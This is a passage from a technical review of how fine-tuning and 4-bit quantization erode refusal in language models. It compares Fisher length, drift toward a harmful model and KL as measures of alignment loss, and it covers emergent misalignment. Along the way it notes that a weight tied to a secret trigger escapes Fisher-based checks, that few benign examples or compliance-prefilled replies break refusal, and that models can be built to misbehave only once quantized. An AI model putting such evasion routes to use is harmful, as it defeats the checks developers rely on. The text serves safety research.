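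F also depends on the prompts used to compute it. If a weight affects only replies to prompts that contain a secret trigger, and none of the chosen prompts contains it, that weight's entries in F are zero. Changing the weight then adds nothing to the Fisher length. The Fisher length therefore lacks the main advantage of Euclidean distance, which counts every weight change.

The choice matters for ordinary prompts too. Guo and colleagues computed F on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and on 100 science questions paired with correct answers. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 on the harmful prompts and 27% on the science questions. Refusal seems to depend on fewer directions than answering science questions does.

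### Why random changes look harmless

As with the safety basin, a random change will almost always miss the sensitive directions if there are only a few. If a model has n weights and d sensitive directions, a random step of length 1 has n components whose squares add up to 1. By symmetry, each square has expected value 1/n, so the squares of the d sensitive components add up to d/n on average.

With seven billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, d/n is about 0.000000014. Suppose F is 100 in each sensitive direction and zero elsewhere. A step of length 0.1 in a sensitive direction then changes the outputs by 0.5 nats, while a random step of the same length changes them by only 0.000000007 nats on average.

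The argument is weaker if refusal depends on a larger part of the model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) found that much of a model's refusal behaviour depended on about 3% of its weights. Changing a random 3% had a negligible effect, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. But in a model with seven billion weights, 3% is 210 million, and a random change to all the weights would put 3% of its squared length in those 210 million. The d/n argument offers strong protection only if the number of sensitive directions within them is far smaller than 210 million.

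It also applies only to random changes. Fine-tuning on maths problems often damages refusal, which a random step would hardly ever do.

### How training could turn towards a sensitive direction

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues explain this damage by the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. They assume the aligned model is optimal, meaning it gives every reply exactly the probability its developers want. Any change in its probabilities then reduces alignment, by an amount equal to the KL divergence from the original model on the alignment prompts. For small weight changes, this divergence is approximately ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

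They then define the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few directions account for nearly all of F. Together they form the sensitive subspace.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at some minimum rate, γ.

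After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g + ½ t² Hg,

where g and H now stand for the gradient and the second-derivative matrix of the fine-tuning loss. By initial orthogonality, the first term stays almost clear of the sensitive subspace. By curvature coupling, the second doesn't.

An example with two weights shows how the path bends. Let u and v both start at zero, let the fine-tuning loss be −u + u · v, and suppose that only v affects alignment. At the start, the loss has a slope of −1 with respect to u and 0 with respect to v, so training raises u and leaves v unchanged. But the slope with respect to v equals u, so training starts to lower v once u is above zero. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about −t²/2.

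If F is 100 for v, the alignment loss is ½ · 100 · (t²/2)² = 12.5 t⁴. The loss is 0.00125 nats at t = 0.1 and 0.02 nats at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues derive this fourth-power law, which holds because the movement grows with t² and the loss grows with the square of the movement.

The law describes KL, but a score can change more gradually. Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to 2.5 points at t = 0.1 and 10 points at t = 0.2, only a fourfold increase. Springer and colleagues say the law explains the sudden safety failures seen in practice, but their experiments don't test the exponent because they don't measure alignment loss against training time.

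### Whether the damage is inevitable

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when their condition holds. But by assuming curvature coupling, they already assume that training turns towards the sensitive subspace, which is most of what needs explaining. They don't measure γ for a real model, which they say would take a prohibitive amount of computation. They also don't check that the fine-tuning gradients in their experiments start out perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.

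The proof also has a gap. It shows that the alignment loss is at least a term proportional to t⁴ minus an error that may be proportional to t³, and the error can be larger than the term when the training time t is short. At t = 0.01, for example, t³ is a hundred times t⁴. A more careful argument might remove the error, but the current proof doesn't establish that the loss must grow early in training. When the sensitive subspace rotates during training, the result also requires the coupling to be strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

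Assuming the model is optimal causes a different problem. A real model that answers some harmful requests isn't optimal, and fine-tuning could make it refuse more of them. Measured by KL, this improvement would be a loss. An appendix replaces optimality with a weaker assumption, but that assumption is essentially the lower bound on alignment loss that the proof needs.

Benign fine-tuning doesn't always cause damage. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two ordinary chat models on 100 instructions, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 6.2% to 2.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 4.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. With 5,000 instructions, it rose to 44.8% in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. Damage from benign fine-tuning is common, but whether it happens, and how badly, depends on the model, the data and the method.

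### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues also tested whether F can identify dangerous fine-tuning. They computed F from 100 safe replies in BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. F is too large to compute for a whole model, so they treated each weight matrix separately and compressed it to 4,096 numbers by random projection. Their Overlap Score is ΔᵀFΔ for the compressed weight change, averaged over the matrices in each layer.

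They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets. Three were benign: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random instructions from Alpaca and 100 school maths problems (GSM8K). Three were "seemingly benign": 100 Alpaca instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they damage safety, a set of risky financial advice and a set of bad medical advice. The last, Pure Bad, contained harmful requests with compliant answers. A judge model then rated the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

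| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
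| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Training all the weights gave a much lower Overlap Score for the benign datasets than for Pure Bad and the two sets of bad advice. But the score for the selected Alpaca data didn't clearly differ from those of the benign sets, even though that data raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. This is the dataset for which a developer would most need the score, because its instructions look ordinary, whereas anyone who reads a set of bad medical advice can see that it is risky.

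Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original F doesn't capture, or that LoRA's effects depend more on curvature. They didn't test either explanation. In two of the LoRA runs, Llama's harmfulness was 1.10, slightly below its starting value, although they say that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

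The score's link to KL is also weaker than the formula implies. F requires replies sampled from the model, but both Springer's and Guo's teams used fixed replies, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) showed that this matrix doesn't generally capture the second-order information that the true one does. In the margin example, if a model refuses 98% of the time (p = 0.98), the true value is 0.0196. Using only refusals gives (1 − p)², or 0.0004, which is 49 times too small.

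Springer and colleagues found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every part of the model they examined, which supports the claim that sensitivity is low-rank. Sample size explains some of this, because a matrix built from 100 replies can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They present the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before deployment and say it requires only the fine-tuning dataset and a precomputed F. But its formula also needs the finished weight change, so a developer can compute it only after fine-tuning, when it can at best replace the safety test.

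### Whether safety has its own subspace

If refusal depended on directions that other abilities don't use, a developer could protect it by keeping fine-tuning out of them. Some repair methods rely on a similar idea. *LSSF* (2026), for example, extracts a low-rank safety component and adds it back to a fine-tuned model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such a separate subspace exists and found no evidence of one. (A workshop version had the stronger title *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*.)

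They used five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the main directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace.

The share of an update's squared length that lay in the subspace was no larger for harmful updates than for maths updates. But the main directions had unusually large effects for both. In Llama-3.2-1B, a quarter of the directions retained 39% of the increase in harmfulness and 35% of the gain in maths, compared with 20% and 17% for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions contribute to learning in general.

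Their figures for Llama-2-7B fit this conclusion less well. The main directions retained 36% of the increase in harmfulness, while random directions retained 10%. For the maths gain, the figures were 40% and 30%, so the advantage over random directions was larger for harm than for maths. The maths gain in this model was only ten percentage points, so rounding and noise could explain some of the difference.

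In another test, they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part of the update that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance, and removing the main directions reduced maths performance more than removing random ones did. They also compared the main directions of the updates. If alignment and harmful training acted on a common safety subspace, those two updates should overlap most, but in every layer of every model some other pair overlapped more.

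The results held when they aligned a model with a different training method, and they also found no separate safety region when they compared internal activations in a similar way. Ponkshe and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing the safety-critical weights wasn't enough to preserve alignment.

None of this rules out the sensitive subspace in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. Ponkshe and colleagues derived their subspaces from weight differences instead of F. They accept that some directions strongly affect refusal in a given model, but deny that these directions form a stable subspace that affects only safety. The Alignment Instability Condition requires only that a few directions strongly affect refusal, and these directions may also affect other abilities.

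But if other abilities do use them, initial orthogonality becomes less plausible. A maths update could then move along the sensitive directions from its first step, and alignment loss would grow with t² without any bending. Springer and colleagues recognise this case but set it aside as trivial. It may be the more common one, and measuring the fine-tuning gradient's initial overlap with the sensitive subspace would help show whether it is.

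### Using the Fisher length

For a model with seven billion weights, F has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A developer who already has the altered model doesn't need them, because ΔᵀFΔ is the average of (g · Δ)² over sampled replies. But running the altered model on the same replies gives an estimate of the KL itself, takes less computation than finding g, and doesn't require the change to be small.

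The Fisher length is more useful before the copy exists, because it can rank many proposed changes. The largest eigenvalue of F also limits the Fisher length of any change of a given Euclidean length, whatever its direction. If that eigenvalue is 100, a change of Euclidean length 0.002 has a Fisher length of at most 0.02, so it can alter a score on the chosen prompts by no more than about one point.

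The evidence is less favourable for larger changes. On the toy network in *RL's Razor*, weight change weighted by the Fisher matrix predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The Fisher length is still the best-justified distance between weights, because it follows from KL and has a known sensitivity, but that justification holds only for small steps and for the prompts the developer chose.

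## Fine-tuning: which distance tracks the loss of alignment

In fine-tuning runs, how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much refusal a model loses. Movement towards a known harmful model is a better guide, and so is the change in output probabilities. But neither measure has a safe limit that holds across models.

### Drift towards a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked where the weights went while models trained on harmless data. To get a "danger direction", they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights from the copy's. They got a "safety direction" the same way, from a copy trained to prefer safe replies. During ordinary fine-tuning, they then computed

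drift towards danger = Δ · v,

where Δ is the weight change so far and v is the danger direction scaled to length 1. If the weights have moved by 10 in total and this projection is 6, the rest of the movement is perpendicular to the danger direction and has length 8.

The main run used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. A reward model rated the replies to harmful questions, with higher scores for safer replies. As the model's drift, measured as a projection, rose from 0 to about 6, the average score fell only from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. The projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so the model became less safe without moving backwards along that direction.

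Safety was thus far more sensitive to drift late in training than early. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same lag on both datasets. Llama-3.1-8B showed it on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues interpret the lag as the model leaving its safety basin, but a steadily falling margin would produce the same lag.

This is only weak evidence that direction matters. Almost everything grows during training, including the total weight distance, so a rising projection alongside a falling score doesn't show that the projection is the better measure. The danger direction also came from the same kind of training as the benign runs, with the same LoRA rank and learning rate, so some of the movement they share may occur in all such training. The safety direction came from a different method, which might be why the models hardly moved along it. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding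 that the main directions of weight change contribute to learning in general makes this more plausible.

### Changing the direction but not the amount of data

A better test keeps the number of examples fixed and varies the direction in which they push the model. Wang and colleagues scored each training example by the weight update it would cause. After each weight matrix's update is scaled to length 1, the score is the update's projection towards danger minus its projection towards safety. They drew five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group.

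For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the share of harmful replies was 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%, in that order. It fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Scores computed on Llama-3.1 also ranked the groups correctly for Qwen. A reward model that rated the text of each example separated the extremes almost as well, with an average gap of 44 points compared with 50, but it usually got the order of the middle groups wrong.

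The result of ten out of twelve is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose starting points partly by how consistently the resulting scores predicted harm. The scores depend on which weights the researchers start from when they compute the updates, so they looked for starting points where safety was changing fast. When the scores from the best-ranked starting point didn't predict harm consistently, they sometimes used a lower-ranked one.

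Guo and colleagues instead tried to avoid dangerous directions by fine-tuning all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca instructions whose gradients were least similar to the gradient from harmful training. Before this fine-tuning, a version of the model trained on 256 extra safety examples answered none of the harmful test requests. It answered 83.0% of them after training on 100 random instructions and 54.2% after training on the selected ones. With a second way of avoiding conflict, it answered 61.8%. But a version trained on 10,000 safety examples answered more harmful requests with the second method (70.6%) than with random selection (63.4%).

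The direction of the gradients affects how much safety a model loses, but avoiding the worst directions still left every model answering more than half of the harmful requests. This may be because the researchers measured the gradients before training, and Springer and colleagues argue that a direction that is harmless at the start may not stay harmless.

A hundred benign examples can therefore be enough to destroy refusal, but these runs also damaged the model's general knowledge. Training the 256-example model on 100 instructions cut its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 66% to 52%. With 5,000 instructions the score fell to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 instructions instead, the MMLU score held at 68% and the model answered 24.5% of the harmful requests.

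The damage is also easy to reverse. After the 100-instruction runs, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to 0%. In the version with 10,000 safety examples, starting the reply with a refusal phrase cut that share from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that much of a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its reply.

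### How well KL ranks the runs

*RL's Razor* linked forgotten skills to KL divergence but didn't test refusal. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* reports numbers for both KL and harmful replies. It fine-tuned two models on 3,000 Dolly examples per run, using the examples with the largest gradients, those with moderate gradients, or a random set.

| Model and training examples | KL involving the aligned model | Harmful requests answered |
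|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, moderate gradients | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, moderate gradients | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Within each model, runs with a larger KL gave more harmful replies. With three runs per model, both rankings would match by chance one time in 36, so this is encouraging but far from conclusive. A single KL limit wouldn't work for both models, because Llama answered 9.8% of harmful requests at a KL of 0.11, while Qwen answered only 5.8% at 0.17.

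### Equal weight distance, unequal outputs

Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, compared weight distance with output change more directly, though on maths problems rather than safety. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices, BA, to a weight matrix, and B starts at zero. They froze A and trained a limited number of entries in B, chosen either at random or by their gradients in a short trial.

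They then trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. With 10,000 trainable entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9.5% to 64.2% on school maths problems when they used gradients to choose the entries, but only to 9.8% when they chose them at random. In similar runs on harder maths problems, the random entries moved by a similar total amount to the gradient-chosen ones, but the model's most likely next tokens hardly changed. The pattern was similar when they measured the change with KL.

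This seems to happen because successive GRPO gradients point in almost unrelated directions. Most entries move back and forth, and only a few move consistently in one direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradients agree much more from step to step, and random entries worked nearly as well as chosen ones. The comparison of weight distance with outputs covered only GRPO, so weight distance may be less misleading for supervised training.

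Even so, a developer who relied on weight distance would have raised a false alarm about the randomly placed updates. The same developer would have missed the harmful fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B that Chen and colleagues measured, because its refusals collapsed although its weights had barely moved.

### Limiting a distance during training

If a distance tracks the loss of alignment, keeping it small during fine-tuning should preserve alignment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tested this with a distance that depends on direction. They subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model and called the difference the alignment direction. During fine-tuning they minimised

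task loss + λ ‖Δ⊥‖²,

where Δ⊥ is the part of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose this penalty because models tolerated much more movement along the alignment direction than along a harmful one. The ratio was about 13 in Llama-2 and 67 in Gemma-2.

When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, the penalty reduced the average share of harmful replies to malicious requests from 35.5% to 6.9%. It also slightly improved performance on the tasks.

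It is less clear that the direction mattered. The cosine similarity between harmful updates and the alignment direction averaged 0.00063, so 99.99996% of a harmful update's squared length was perpendicular to that direction. If the alignment direction is a single direction in the whole weight space, the penalty covers almost the entire update and is nearly the same as a penalty on Euclidean distance. Almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, so the low similarity is weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' interpretation that harm lies outside the alignment direction.

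They also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and harmful replies stayed common. But that penalty leaves almost all of the update unconstrained, so it would probably fail whichever direction they chose. A fairer test would apply an equally strong penalty to the whole weight change. One hint comes from a variant that steered training away from directions found with harmful data. Harmful replies averaged 9.0% with this variant, compared with 3.2% for the main method, which limits nearly all movement, and 14.8% with no penalty.

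Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting either weights or activations alone is insufficient. (This is not the group that described the safety basin.) Take a layer with weights W and input h. If fine-tuning changes them by ΔW and Δh, the product Wh changes by approximately

W Δh + ΔW h.

In a single layer, the first term can be large even if ΔW is tiny, and the second can be large even if Δh is tiny. But on a fixed prompt, a layer's input changes only because the weights of earlier layers have changed, so both terms are small if the weight change in every layer is small enough. The argument therefore shows that limiting the change in some of the weights can fail, but not that limiting the change in all of them must fail.

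Their own method combines two limits. The first adjusts the updates to part of each feed-forward layer so that they barely affect its output on a sample of harmful prompts. An update can be long if it has little effect on those prompts, so this limit resembles the Fisher length more than Euclidean distance. The second penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal. The researchers identify these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into simpler components.

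They compared the method with AsFT after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. The table gives the average share of harmful replies.

| Model | No limit | AsFT | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5% | 18.9% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 33.7% | 24.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |

Using both limits preserved more safety, and on these tasks gave higher accuracy than AsFT. But limiting only the weights still beat most rival methods, and limiting only the activations still beat AsFT. The two limits therefore complement each other, which is a weaker claim than the theory was meant to support. The method also uses harmful prompts during training, while AsFT needs only the two sets of weights, so some of the method's advantage over AsFT may come from the extra information.

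Neither method is guaranteed to work. When Peng, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, harmful replies reached 68% with both limits and 82% with AsFT, which is about the same as the 80% with no limit.

Results from the two papers are also hard to compare. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on clean news-classification data with no limit led to 2.4% harmful replies in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 45.3% in Peng, Zhang and colleagues'. The number of percentage points by which a method lowers this rate depends heavily on how high the rate would otherwise have been.

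### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reports that the discovery was accidental, and *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) notes that matched control datasets didn't have the effect. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

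Fine-tuning is the hardest case for any distance, because training very few numbers can have a very wide effect. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA update. For a 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix, such an update takes only 10,000 numbers to specify, less than a millionth of the weights in a 14-billion-weight model. A distance based on rank, or on how many numbers were trained, would therefore be tiny for this change.

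A low-rank update can still be long, though. When Rao and colleagues repeated the rank-one experiment, they followed the earlier work in using a large scaling factor, 256, which multiplies the effect of the few trained weights. A rank-one change also has the largest spectral norm possible for its Euclidean length, so the spectral norm would be more likely to detect it than a count of trained weights would.

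Refusal tests can miss emergent misalignment too. Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of it with StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, because the models mainly gave harmful answers to innocent questions and handled harmful ones largely as before. A distance that predicted refusal perfectly could therefore still fail to predict emergent misalignment, which is a problem for almost all the evidence from fine-tuning.

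### Whether the onset is sudden

Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, both in behaviour and in the LoRA weights. The sharpness of the behavioural transition may depend on how behaviour was scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that coarse scores can make a model's abilities seem to appear suddenly. In Rao and colleagues' summary of the argument, the same abilities improve smoothly under a finer measure.

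The usual score for emergent misalignment is coarse in this way. A judge model rates each reply's alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent reply counts as misaligned if its rating is below 30. Suppose training steadily lowers the average rating, individual ratings follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 10, and all replies are coherent.

| Average rating | Replies counted as misaligned |
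|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 40 | 16% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 10 | 98% |

The average falls by 10 each time, but the share of misaligned replies climbs by only 2 points at first and later by 34.

Some sudden changes may not be artefacts of scoring, so the LoRA weights matter. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran a version that started and ended with safe advice. At each step, they compared the direction from the current weights to those five steps earlier with the direction to those five steps later. A cosine similarity of −1 means that training is moving in a straight line, and +1 means that it has turned back on itself.

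The paper reports a spike at around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the changes in misbehaviour. In later phases the similarity rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. This is evidence against using a turn in the LoRA weights as an alarm, but it isn't strong. The paper compares the spike in a rank-one run with misbehaviour in a rank-32 run, and the experiment used only one model and measured misbehaviour with eight questions, each asked 50 times.

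Rao and colleagues found that a difference in answer length explained why a realigned model seemed to resist further misalignment. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and this recovery at first appeared even more sudden than the onset of misalignment. A second round of risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappeared as well, but this is less certain because they also describe a trend of realignment soon after they matched the lengths.

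Their tests sampled replies at temperature 1, so the expected share of misaligned replies can't jump as the weights change, but it's uncertain how steeply it changes. To find out, someone would have to save the weights frequently around the onset of misalignment and plot the average rating, or preferably the probabilities of particular good and bad replies, against several distances.

### Predicting where the misbehaviour appears

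Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is predictable from how close a test prompt is to the training data. Before fine-tuning, they averaged the model's internal activations over the training prompts. They then measured the distance between this average and the activations for each of 822 other prompts, defined as one minus the cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, a judge model rated how evil the replies were.

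The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the reply tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07. The relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker than −0.73, since the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The judge's ratings also correlated at only 0.60 with a human's.

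The form of the data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the meaning, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Advice may be closer than code to the questions in the usual tests, but that can't fully explain the drop, because rewriting the insecure code as advice also reduced misalignment.

They also looked for a common direction of misalignment in the activations. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. Directions in the weights may also differ between kinds of harmful data. If they do, a danger direction computed from one kind of data could miss drift towards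 another kind of harm.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also links the spread of misalignment to activations before fine-tuning. It found that the overlap between training and test prompts could explain detailed differences in alignment scores afterwards. It also tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None achieved a similar or lower training loss while improving behaviour elsewhere, so changing the schedule may not be enough to learn the narrow task without the broad harm.

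Both studies measure the distance between prompts, not between models. That distance doesn't measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model, but it can help developers decide what to test. Prompts close to the fine-tuning data are the best place to start, even if they look harmless and would never appear in a refusal benchmark.

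## Quantization: changes of equal size with different effects

Quantization changes a model's weights by an amount we can calculate, so it is a good test of whether the size of a weight change determines its effect on refusal. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that changes of equal size made the same model more compliant, less compliant or neither, depending on their pattern.

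### How rounding changes the weights

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit number 256. To store weights in so few bits, the software splits each row of a weight matrix into groups, often of 64 weights, and spaces the allowed values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in the group. With b bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

s = (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1).

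Quantization then rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value, at most about s/2 away. If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.45, the 4-bit gap is 0.05, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The 8-bit gap is 17 times smaller, about 0.003.

Smaller groups usually have narrower ranges and therefore smaller errors, but every group needs its own gap and starting value. If those take 16 bits each, a 4-bit copy with groups of 64 uses 4.5 bits per weight, and one with groups of 32 uses 5.

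The rounding error, E, is the quantized weights minus the original ones, so its length is the weight distance between the original and quantized models. Kaya reports this distance for two models. Quantizing to 4 bits moved a typical matrix by 9.3% of its length in one and 9.4% in the other. The same method should move it by a little over 0.5% at 8 bits.

Unlike fine-tuning, ordinary rounding does not follow a gradient towards new behaviour. (Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can prepare a model that misbehaves only once it is quantized.) Researchers can also build other weight changes of exactly the same length and compare their effects with those of rounding.

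### Flips and net shifts

If 50 prompts change from refusal to compliance and 50 others change from compliance to refusal, 100 prompts have flipped, but the net shift, which is the change in the refusal rate, is zero.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues quantized Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy on seven standard tests stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The same can happen in the reward models that developers use to train other models on human preferences. In one case in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit rounding reversed 3.99% of a reward model's choices between two replies, while its accuracy changed by 0.03 points.

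About as many answers improve as get worse, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the margin between the model's two most probable options. This margin tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In one 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general-knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. If the original model got 60% of questions right, 3.0% of all answers would go from right to wrong. Another 5.3% would change from a wrong answer to a different one, and accuracy would stay the same if just over half of those became right.

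Small margins predict most flips. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), questions on which the original model gave its top answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of one test set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the format. But at 4 bits, one copy also flipped its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

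The distance between two models' output distributions predicts how often their most probable tokens differ. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models with their originals, token by token on the same text. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the mean total variation between the outputs. At a mean total variation of 0.03, the most probable token therefore usually changed at about 3% of positions.

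KL is harder to convert into flips. Flips grow roughly with the square root of KL, because KL is roughly quadratic in a small change. But the multiplier varied fourfold between models and texts, so a developer can't use one conversion for all of them.

Neither distance gives the direction of the change. Almeida Felicio found that compression pushed close decisions towards the other option about half the time (a median of 50.4%). These were next-token choices in general, and refusal may behave differently.

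One possible difference is that quantization shrinks decision margins. Kaya, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied sixteen models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026) and found that quantization shrank margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affected some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear.

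Multiplying every margin by 0.8 wouldn't flip any choice under greedy decoding, because no margin would change sign. But other disturbances would then flip choices more often. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 changes the sign of a margin of 1 in 0.6% of cases, and of a margin of 0.8 in 2.3%. The shrinkage weakens refusals and compliances alike, so in a model that refuses almost everything, most flips would turn refusals into compliances, while the refusal rate of a model that refuses half the time could rise or fall.

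Margins only partly explain how quantization affects refusal. Razan and Shivam (2026), as summarised by Kaya, found that the refusals that flipped at 4 bits were those with the smallest margins, but a model that treated quantization error as random noise predicted too few flips.

### Three small models at 8 and 4 bits

Kaya tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, giving each original and its quantized copies the same prompts. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts. The other used 562 harmful requests and prefilled each reply with eight tokens of compliance, since refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. The models generated all replies with greedy decoding, and a larger language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

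Kaya used the 8-bit copies as a baseline for flips. When the start of the reply was forced, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's text, and the judged label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. Yet no model's rate of harmful replies changed by more than 1.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Rerunning the original weights on 100 prompts gave identical text every time, so the flips came from the rounding.

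At 4 bits, the share of changed labels roughly doubled, to between 8.0% and 18.5%. Sampling alone can change about as many. Two sampled runs of the original Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original differed from a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%.

Quantization changed the rates in two cases, in opposite directions. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit copy on 13. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests at 4 bits, up from 18.0% at full precision. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

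Llama's quantized copy also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. It treated plainly worded safe requests about as before.

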